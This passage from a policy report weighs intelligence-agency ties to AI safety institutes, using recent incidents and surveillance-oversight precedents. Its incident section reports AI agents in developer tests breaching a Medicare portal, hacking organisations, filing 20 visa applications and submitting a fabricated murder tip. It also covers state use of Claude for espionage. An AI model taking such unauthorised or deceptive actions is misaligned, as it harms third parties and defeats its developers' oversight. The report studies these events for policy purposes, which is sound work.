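Publicity had more effect. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing transcripts of its own tests. It referred to OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other developers to do the same kind of review.

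### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about a breach of one of its websites, so the delays in this case are unusually easy to measure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States). OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent read some non-public files, but the portal held national totals and no patient histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

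OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past tests. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

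The AI Safety Institute heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the news then took 9 days to reach the institute from elsewhere in the Australian government. A rule giving companies three days to report would have cut the delay by about 26 days, and better communication between officials would have cut it by a few more. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government could have shortened the initial period of up to 54 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

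Australia also has an intelligence agency that works on this problem, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD is the counterpart to GCHQ and contains the Australian Cyber Security Centre, much as GCHQ contains the NCSC. On 24 July ASD (2026) published lessons from OpenAI's escaped agents. On 11 August ASD (2026) warned organisations with online services that AI agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale". It gave this warning without knowing that an agent had done this to an Australian government website more than seven weeks earlier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre learned of the incident only on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

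The centre still heard roughly four days before the AI Safety Institute did. A closer link between the two might have saved those four days, a small gain in an affair that lasted three months.

High-level contact with the company did not bring prompt formal notice either. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the company had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, but the government received no formal notice until a week after the meeting. It is not public whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

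The Australian government's remedies deal mostly with reporting and regulation. It has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reports within a fixed time, a new regulator that can test models and fine companies, and work on a possible criminal offence. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies now decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. Experts in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* also wanted faster reporting and more money for the AI Safety Institute.

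### Visa forms and a false murder tip

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told American officials about its agents' 20 visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, and no published account suggests its staff had noticed anything odd. Anthropic found most of its cases of this kind in a transcript review it had begun in July.

Sources disagree about when the agents sent the applications. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to that August, which fits MeriTalk's account. But a State Department official cited in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025. The government therefore learned of the first application about five months after it was sent if HuffPost is right, or about 14 months after if the official is.

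Anthropic disclosed another case at about the same time. On 18 July, during a test, a Claude model came across a website collecting tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the form with an invented sighting near the crime scene. A spam filter stopped the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The city police department was the body that needed to know, and an intelligence agency would have had little to contribute.

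Clayton, an intelligence official, took charge after the visa disclosure. On 9 October, his Super Intelligence Force told companies that notifying the government was "not optional", though it named no penalty for failing to do so. His seniority may make companies report sooner in future. But the head of a civilian department could also ask companies, as he did, to admit what happened, help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat.

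### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was much closer to an intelligence agency's usual work. Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious use of Claude in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the model to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few important points.

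Over about ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It did not name the authorities or give the date it first contacted them.

Even in this case Anthropic noticed first, because the evidence was in how a customer used its product, and it could stop that use itself by closing the accounts. An agency could have added information Anthropic could not see, such as whether the same group was using another company's model or what it did with the stolen material. An agency may have done so, since Anthropic mentioned cooperation with the authorities without describing it. An agency could also have checked Anthropic's conclusion about China, which outside security researchers complained they could not judge because Anthropic had published too little evidence. Private confirmation would not have helped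 those researchers, but it would have helped officials decide how to respond.

An intelligence link is easiest to justify in this incident. This is also the one incident that involved user data, and Anthropic examined that data itself.

### Britain's test of Mythos

AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though no attack or accident had prompted it to. The institute had access to the model, so it could measure the danger directly without waiting for a company to report a problem. Ministers then passed its findings to businesses in their open letter, and the head of the NCSC published his own warning.

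The decisive information came from AISI's tests. Transformer reports that the institute routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss, which suggests that skilled testers mattered more here than secret sources. The NCSC contributed its reputation and an audience of businesses used to taking its advice. An AI institute would need years to build both, but they come more from the NCSC's public work than from its connection to GCHQ.

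The public advice did not depend on secrets either. On 30 April ASD (2026) gave Australian organisations its own guidance on advanced models. It told them to install security updates promptly, reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, and rehearse their response to an attack. Agencies may have exchanged classified material, and British intelligence services reportedly had access to Mythos through AISI, but nobody has said that this prevented an attack.

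### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 did not involve modern AI, but both sides of the debate over intelligence ties can cite it. Attackers spread malicious software to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locked the files and demanded payment. In England, the attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

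The software spread using the hacking tool EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. The NSA had reportedly used the underlying flaw for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. On this evidence, an intelligence agency helped create the emergency. But Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the attack, and many hospitals had not installed it even though the NHS's digital agency had told them to.

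The British response is better evidence for close ties. The NCSC, which had opened only seven months earlier, helped lead it alongside the NHS and the National Crime Agency. Hospitals badly needed the coordination. The National Audit Office later found that the health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it locally, so some hospitals did not know whom to tell and called the local police. This supports Hersman's argument that officials should practise before a crisis.

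Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher in Devon who worked for neither the government nor the NHS, stopped the software from spreading. He registered a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to be an off switch. The NCSC published his account on its website the next day. Here, part of an intelligence agency worked openly with an outsider, which would have been harder if it had treated everything about the attack as secret.

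Intelligence was most useful for identifying who was responsible for the WannaCry attack. In December 2017 the British and American governments publicly attributed it to North Korean hackers. The finding mattered for diplomacy, but it came seven months after the attack, too late to help hospitals.

### Who knew what, and when

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who held the decisive information | How long until government knew | What an intelligence link added or could have added |
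|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff had seen related signs in May | Hugging Face and OpenAI together | Up to 5 days for the attack; about 9 days or more for the attacker | Possibly reassurance that no foreign state was involved |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI | 83 days to the first email; 92 to the AI Safety Institute | Perhaps 4 days, by passing the news on sooner |
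| Visa applications | Anthropic, through its review of transcripts | Anthropic | About 5 or 14 months, depending on the source | Nothing before disclosure; political pressure afterwards |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, for the misuse of Claude | No date published | Potentially more about the group and its other victims; actual help unknown |
| Mythos test, April 2026 | Anthropic and AISI, through testing | AISI and Anthropic | No comparable delay, since AISI ran its own test | The NCSC's public standing; any secret contribution unknown |
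| WannaCry, May 2017 | Affected organisations | Microsoft for the repair; Hutchins for the off switch | The same day | Coordination and attribution; the NSA's tool also helped cause the attack |

### Whether accidents and attacks need different help

One might expect accidents inside companies to call for prompt reporting to any competent authority, and attacks by foreign states to call for intelligence. The Medicare and visa cases support the first expectation. Only the companies knew what had happened, and officials mainly needed them to investigate and report sooner. The reports could have gone to a health agency, a police force or an AI institute, as long as someone there read them.

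The second half is only partly true. Foreign hackers carried out the espionage campaign and WannaCry, but private organisations noticed both first, and private individuals did much to stop them. Intelligence helps establish who was responsible and what else they may be doing. A government needs to know this before it retaliates or warns other targets, but it can usually start limiting the damage without knowing.

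The distinction is also hard to apply during an incident, because the victim often does not know which kind it is. For several days in July, Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or someone's runaway test, but it still reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

In April 2023 a hacker stole internal information from OpenAI. Executives assumed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI, according to TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays a New York Times report. They may have been right, but they made that judgment without consulting anyone whose job is to investigate foreign intelligence activity. If companies report only the attacks they believe are state-backed, they will misjudge some state-backed attacks and leave them unreported.

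This case suggests that a link to an intelligence agency has some limited use even in incidents that look like accidents or ordinary crime. A civilian office could receive every report and ask the agency about the few that might involve a foreign state, without the agency needing to see the rest. The office would get a useful answer faster if it already had a way to contact the agency.

### What these cases may leave out

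Six incidents and a few smaller ones are too few to settle the matter, and they are not a random sample, because somebody chose to publish each of them. If an agency warned a developer about a spy last year and the developer quietly blocked him, there may be no public record. Supporters of close ties can fairly say that their best evidence is secret. But failures can also stay secret, including any in which an agency learned of a danger and told nobody, so the missing cases do not all favour one side.

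The AI companies supplied much of the evidence themselves. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore did not cover the warnings that OpenAI staff had seen in May and June. Anthropic itself investigated the misuse of its product in the espionage campaign, and outsiders cannot easily check how many similar campaigns it missed.

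The recent incidents were also mild compared with the emergencies supporters have in mind. No power station failed, and no reported victim died. Prompt reporting would have helped in most of these cases, but if a foreign state used several AI models to attack a country's electricity supply, the response could depend much more on secret information.

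## The case for ties with strict limits, and whether limits hold

In most of the recent incidents, officials needed a few facts quickly, such as whose system had broken in and how, but did not need to read anyone's private conversations. A third position is therefore to keep an AI institute's ties to intelligence agencies but share only findings with them, not the underlying raw data. An agency could learn, for example, that 400 people had used a certain jailbreak, but not who they were or what else they had typed.

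### Who would keep the ties but limit them

The Federation of American Scientists applies this approach to Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA Director both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, which "creates a concentration of authority with no outside validation". It proposes keeping the NSA in the process but having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the tests, with government agencies still making the final decision. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish the criteria for "trusted partners", based on what each organisation does.

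These research centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their contracts restrict outside work. They are less independent of the NSA, because its parent department would choose the assessors.

De Mooy, who accepts security reviews in principle, would add deadlines and penalties. If a review missed its deadline, the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. A developer that lost would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. De Mooy writes that "a transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion," and under her proposal officials who failed to publish the required statistics would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. Repeated failures would send the programme back to legislators for renewal.

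Hickok is more hostile to the NSA's role, but some of her complaints concern missing safeguards that officials could add. She compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that outsiders can eventually examine. Senator Budd and Hersman are nearer the middle of this group. Budd wanted CAISI to work with the NSA and publish its research, while Hersman favors a firewall between shared threat data and law enforcement.

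Most of these proposals would make testing fairer to developers and its results more reliable, but they would do less for the people who use the models. Rules to protect users have to come largely from other fields, where governments have had longer to try them.

### What each limit would have to say

Purpose limitation is a rule that data given for one purpose may not be used for another. A testing agreement with this rule would have to list the permitted uses, such as measuring a model and repairing its flaws, and bind every agency whose staff take part. An agreement that bound only CAISI would leave an NSA evaluator free to take the results back to the NSA. The list also has to be narrow, because including "national security purposes" would permit nearly everything an intelligence agency does.

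Minimisation works best before the data leaves the company, because an agency that receives a full transcript and promises to ignore most of it still has the transcript. The default should be to send no conversations, since deleting the names may not hide who wrote them. Totals can also identify people. If a report mentions "two users at a naval base in Maine", their colleagues could probably name them, so the rule should also forbid very small counts.

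A one-way flow lets an agency give the institute secret intelligence without getting user data in return. To let the agency know how the model performed, the institute could reply on a fixed form giving the model, the test, the score and the margin of error, with no free-text box where someone could paste a user's chat. The agreement would also have to bar questions about individuals. An agency that asks whether a particular email address has an account is running a search, and it should use whatever legal process that search requires.

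Separate staff and systems would stop information from moving informally. A seconded NSA engineer could help design a test, but her login should not give her access to the company's telemetry, and she should not go straight back to a job choosing surveillance targets. This would be hard for a small institute, which may have only a few people who understand both hacking and AI.

A log would record who sent each file, who received it, how many people it concerned, the legal basis and the date for deletion. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes to an entry could be detected. The log is only useful if an inspector outside the chain of command can open it without asking permission. In the United States, that inspector would probably come from the Government Accountability Office or the office of the Commerce Department's inspector general, since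 the federal privacy board currently cannot open new investigations.

Officials can publish a threshold without revealing how they test for it. They might announce, for example, that the government reviews any model able to break into a defended network without human help. De Mooy suggests pairing this with a simpler first screen, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. A draft American bill sets that figure at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. She does not want computing alone to decide which models are reviewed, because developers can make a trained model much more capable with little further computing.

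An unclassified summary would let the public see what the institute tested and how the model did. CAISI has shown that this is possible. NIST published its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance. But the Congressional Research Service points out that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so the summaries depended on officials' goodwill. Under a written duty to publish within, say, 60 days, officials who later withheld a summary would at least be breaking a rule.

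Expiry dates force someone to decide again whether an arrangement is worth keeping. They have to cover the data as well as the arrangement. Otherwise, an agency whose permission to collect data had expired could still keep everything it had already collected.

### Testing without seeing the data

CAISI has started to look for technical ways to enforce some of these limits. On 27 March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data that owners will not hand over. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to run rigorous tests when the data, the model or the test itself must stay confidential. NIST says that evaluators increasingly want their tests to predict how a model behaves in real use, which requires real-world or sensitive data.

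OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, as Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains. Suppose CAISI wanted to know how many people had used a certain jailbreak. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The company keeps its records on its own server and gives CAISI an invented set with the same layout.
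2. CAISI writes a program that counts the users and tries it on the invented records.
3. The company reads the program, checks that it does nothing else, and runs it on the real ones.
4. The company sends back the answer, and CAISI never receives a conversation.

An exact total can still reveal what one person did. If CAISI asked for the total on Monday and again after one customer closed his account, a fall from 400 to 399 would show that he had used the jailbreak. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique for publishing statistics, prevents this by adding a random number to each answer. Its designers measure the protection with a number, epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most *e* to the power of ε. To achieve this for a simple count of people, the company can draw the random number from a distribution whose values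 are typically about 1/ε in size.

With ε at 0.1, the typical error is about 10, and 95% of answers fall within 30 of the truth. CAISI might be told 391 or 408, which is accurate enough for its purpose. One customer's presence makes any given answer at most about 11% more or less likely, so CAISI learns almost nothing about him from it. The protection weakens with each question, however, because the epsilons add up. After 50 such questions the total is 5, and one customer's presence could change the likelihood of the full set of answers by a factor of nearly 150, compared with 1.1 for a single answer. A testing agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their content.

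Even with perfect mathematics, CAISI would have to trust the company to run the program on its complete records, and the company might prefer a low number. An inspector could check a sample on the company's premises. The project is still research, which NIST expects to inform voluntary standards, and the agreement does not oblige any intelligence agency to use the results.

### NASA and the pilots

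American aviation has separated findings from raw reports for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, began collecting the reports for the FAA.

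A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic fills in a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the person for details. They then return the strip as proof of the report and remove identifying details before the report enters the database. The FAA receives warnings and can search the database, but does not learn who reported. Under its own rules, it cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

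CAISI could play the role for AI that NASA plays in aviation incident reporting. Companies would send it their incident reports, and it would pass on the lessons without the users' conversations. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas thousands of crews fly similar routes, so removing a developer's name from a report would rarely conceal its identity. The method would therefore protect users much better than it would protect companies. CAISI is also closer to the officials it would be shielding people from, because the National Cyber Director helps to manage it, whereas NASA had no reason to favour the FAA.

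### A law that removes personal information first

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to the present problem, because intelligence agencies receive much of what companies share under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, Congress passed the law to help companies and the government understand cyber threats together. A company may share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that controls malicious software. Before sharing one, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is there and that does not directly relate to the threat. It can check by hand or use software.

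The Act also limits agencies to using the data for cybersecurity and a list of serious matters, including threats to life, the exploitation of children, and espionage. They generally may not use it to bring enforcement actions against a company's lawful activities. The Department of Homeland Security runs the main automated system for receiving the data, and Congress barred the president from giving that job to the NSA. The NSA still gets the indicators, because the system passes them to the Defense Department, but only after the company has removed the information the Act requires it to remove. These rules match the third position almost exactly.

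Companies have good reasons to follow the rules. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act protects companies that share data from some lawsuits, exempts the data from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that these protections depend on keeping to the Act's privacy limits. A company that carelessly sent whole customer files could therefore lose its protection.

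For AI, the Act has two gaps. A company has to remove only information it *knows* to be personal, and it may know little about a long conversation that nobody has read. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a cyber threat indicator, because tricking a chatbot into writing a phishing email defeats a safeguard but does not necessarily threaten the security of the computers that run the chatbot. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and update its sharing procedures.

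The Act lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further short extension runs out on 11 December (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). The House wants to renew the Act until 2035 through the annual defence bill. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). In early December, Congress was still negotiating another stopgap budget to last until late March (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*).

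Inspectors general from seven departments and agencies must report jointly on the Act every two years. Their published joint reports describe no case in which an agency misused personal information. The inspectors have been more worried that the system does not work well enough. In 2020 the Homeland Security inspector general found that many indicators came with too little background to be useful, and blamed low participation and a shortage of staff. A 2024 report from the same office found that the number of indicators shared through the automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. On this record, the privacy rules held, but the system they governed was carrying less and less information.

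### The FBI's 278,000 improper searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test, because the agencies already hold the raw data and the limits apply to how officials use it. That data includes messages from Americans who wrote to foreign targets. FBI staff may search it for an American's name or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

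In May 2023 the DNI's office released an opinion that Judge Rudolph Contreras of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had written a year earlier. The opinion disclosed more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) quotes the judge describing a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries" and reports that the FBI searched for racial justice protesters, among others. An analyst also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence (Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023)). Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign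 influence.

Anchorage Daily News also describes a batch of searches that had no proper basis but exposed no one's messages, because they did not lead anyone to open raw Section 702 data. Even so, Contreras was worried enough to warn that he might substantially limit the number of FBI staff with access.

The rule had been clear throughout, but the FBI's computers made it easy to break because they included Section 702 data in searches by default. Some staff apparently did not realise they were searching it. From 2021 the FBI required staff to opt in to searching this data, get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and, later, give written reasons. Congress put many of these controls into law in 2024.

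The number of searches then fell steeply. The Western Journal, relaying Fox News, gives almost 3.4 million for the year to November 2021 and 204,000 for the next. More than half of the larger figure came from one investigation into suspected Russian hacking, so the drop overstates the change in ordinary behaviour. Forever Wars' *How To Deter FBI Surveillance Crime* (2023) notes that a different counting method puts the second year's total at only 119,383. More recent figures are easier to compare. The FBI made about 57,000 searches in 2023 and 7,400 in 2025, according to a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff report summarised in Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (Collins, 2026) shows that the 2025 number was slightly higher than 2024's.

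The board's staff also found that 98.5% of FBI searches complied with the rules. At that rate, only about 110 of the searches in 2025 would have been improper. Some misuse continued after the first reforms, but on a much smaller scale. An April 2023 court opinion described improper searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023).

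These percentages leave out searches that nobody counted. FBI staff had a menu that let them narrow their results to messages involving one person. When that person was an American, using the menu worked much like a new search, but the system did not record it as one. The Justice Department told the court about the problem in February 2025. The FBI switched the tool off the next month and later restored it with changes, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, which relays a WIRED report. In March 2026 the court criticised such filters more broadly. Laperruque (2026), a critic of the programme, argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the CIA and the NSA had also used them to read Americans' messages without the required checks. Because nobody logged these searches, auditors had no reason to look at them.

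The public still cannot read the March 2026 opinion. Two Democratic senators and a coalition of civil-liberties groups said in letters that the law required the government to declassify it by 13 September (Starks, 2026, *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*). The coalition told Congress to stop relying on "executive branch self-policing". On 24 November, EPIC sued Clayton's office for the opinion.

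### MI5's unlawful store of data

Britain's worst recent failure to keep to limits on surveillance data was at MI5, the domestic security agency. MI5 must limit how many people can see intercepted material and destroy it once there is no longer a good reason to keep it. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019, because one of its computer systems lacked adequate controls on copying and deletion. Throughout this period, MI5 assured ministers and judges in its applications for new warrants that its safeguards were good enough. The tribunal also found that the Home Office had failed to ask proper questions after learning of the risk.

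MI5 staff had known of serious problems for years before the agency formally told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in February 2019. The commissioner then sent inspectors and required changes, and the government told Parliament about the problems in May. Privacy International and Liberty, another campaign group, obtained internal documents through their tribunal case. The tribunal agreed with them on the main points but declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

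### Which limits held

| Limit | Where a government tried it | What happened | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intermediary | NASA's aviation reports | No leaked identity, according to NASA | No known problem |
| Removal before sharing | 2015 Act | No misuse in the inspectors' published joint reports | Inspectors, who criticised low use and quality instead |
| Rule on what staff may search for | FBI, before the 2021 reforms | Failed on a large scale | Justice Department reviewers |
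| Software defaults, approvals and written reasons | FBI, after 2021 | Far fewer recorded searches, but filters escaped the count | Justice Department |
| Timely deletion | MI5, 2014 to 2019 | Failed for years | MI5 staff, long before the agency told its overseer |
| Deadline for publication | Surveillance court's March 2026 opinion | Government missed it | Senators and campaign groups |
| Expiry date | Section 702, June 2026 | Collection barely changed | Nothing hidden |

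Limits that kept personal data from reaching an agency worked better than limits on data it already held, which supports the third position's main idea. But the comparison makes that idea look somewhat stronger than it is, because few officials would be tempted to misuse a pilot's account of a missed turn or the address of a criminal's server. Chatbot logs would tempt them much more. Also, the evidence for the 2015 Act's good record comes from inspectors whose colleagues run the system, so they may have missed things.

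The successful limits on agency-held data changed what staff could do at their screens. Requiring an analyst to tick a box before the data appeared worked much better than giving him a rule to remember. Such controls can still fail if they are defined too narrowly. Engineers had built them around the word "query", so they did not cover the filters, which did the same work under another name. An agreement between an AI institute and an intelligence agency would need to define a transfer by its effect, so that letting an NSA engineer read a transcript on CAISI's screen counted as one.

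Insiders found nearly all of these failures. An outsider could hardly have discovered that a menu in a secret database was running uncounted searches. Outsiders mattered later, when they forced the government to publish what it knew and gave Congress a reason to act. At MI5, staff knew what was wrong, but the managers between them and the commissioner delayed reporting it. An institute would therefore need staff with a duty to report problems directly to an independent inspector.

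Expiry dates gave the oddest results. Surveillance under Section 702 continued almost unchanged after the law lapsed, because the court's earlier approval was still in force. When the 2015 Act lapsed, the legal protections for voluntary sharing ended at once, and Cybersecurity Dive reported doubts that companies which had stopped sharing would start again with the next deadline so close. Expiry therefore disrupted sharing under the 2015 Act more than surveillance under Section 702, even though the Act had stronger privacy rules. An expiry date for an AI agreement would have to end the access itself, even if an earlier approval was still in force.

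### Too weak in an emergency, or too slow

Critics expect officials to waive the limits as soon as they matter, and there is a strong precedent for this. In October 2001, a few weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some communications of people in the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, but the government did not bring it under the surveillance court until January 2007, more than five years after it began as an emergency measure.

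A well-drafted agreement could include an explicit exception for emergencies. It might let an official lift a limit for 72 hours, require immediate notice to the inspector, and order the agency to delete whatever it received unless a judge let it keep the data. De Mooy's public log of waivers would show how often officials did this. These rules would not stop a president whose lawyers told him he could ignore the law, as some of Bush's did. The best protection against that is for the institute never to hold the data. CAISI cannot hand over chats it does not have, although officials could still seek them from the company.

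Supporters of close ties, by contrast, complain that limits cause delays. The 35 business associations lobbying for the 2015 Act say that defenders' ability to keep up with attackers depends on how quickly they share information. The White House was also concerned about speed when it cut the planned review of new models from 90 days to 30. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. He was concerned about commercial delay, not crisis response, but a slow review could still deter companies from joining a voluntary scheme.

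Strict rules can also make people too cautious. In a report, the oversight board's staff worried that the FBI's reforms had made some agents reluctant to run proper searches. An analyst who fears discipline for a bad search may skip many good ones, and nobody will know what those searches would have found. But the sharp fall in FBI searches does not seem to have ruined the programme. In the same report, the staff credited searches about Americans with helping to stop several threats, and found that almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained Section 702 information.

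A limit causes less delay if lawyers do their review before an attack. The delay could be serious if a lawyer has to read each message between the institute and an agency during the attack, but an engineer can fill in a fixed, pre-approved form within minutes. That form would be enough to report which model an attacker is using and which defences have stopped it.

A company's summary would not be enough in every case. When a foreign group uses a chatbot to plan a break-in, its conversations may contain clues that only an intelligence officer would recognise, such as a nickname or a habit of working, and a summary could easily leave them out. An agency that needs the full text can already use a warrant or a Section 702 directive. These routes take longer than informally asking a colleague at the institute, but they leave a record and involve somebody outside the agency.
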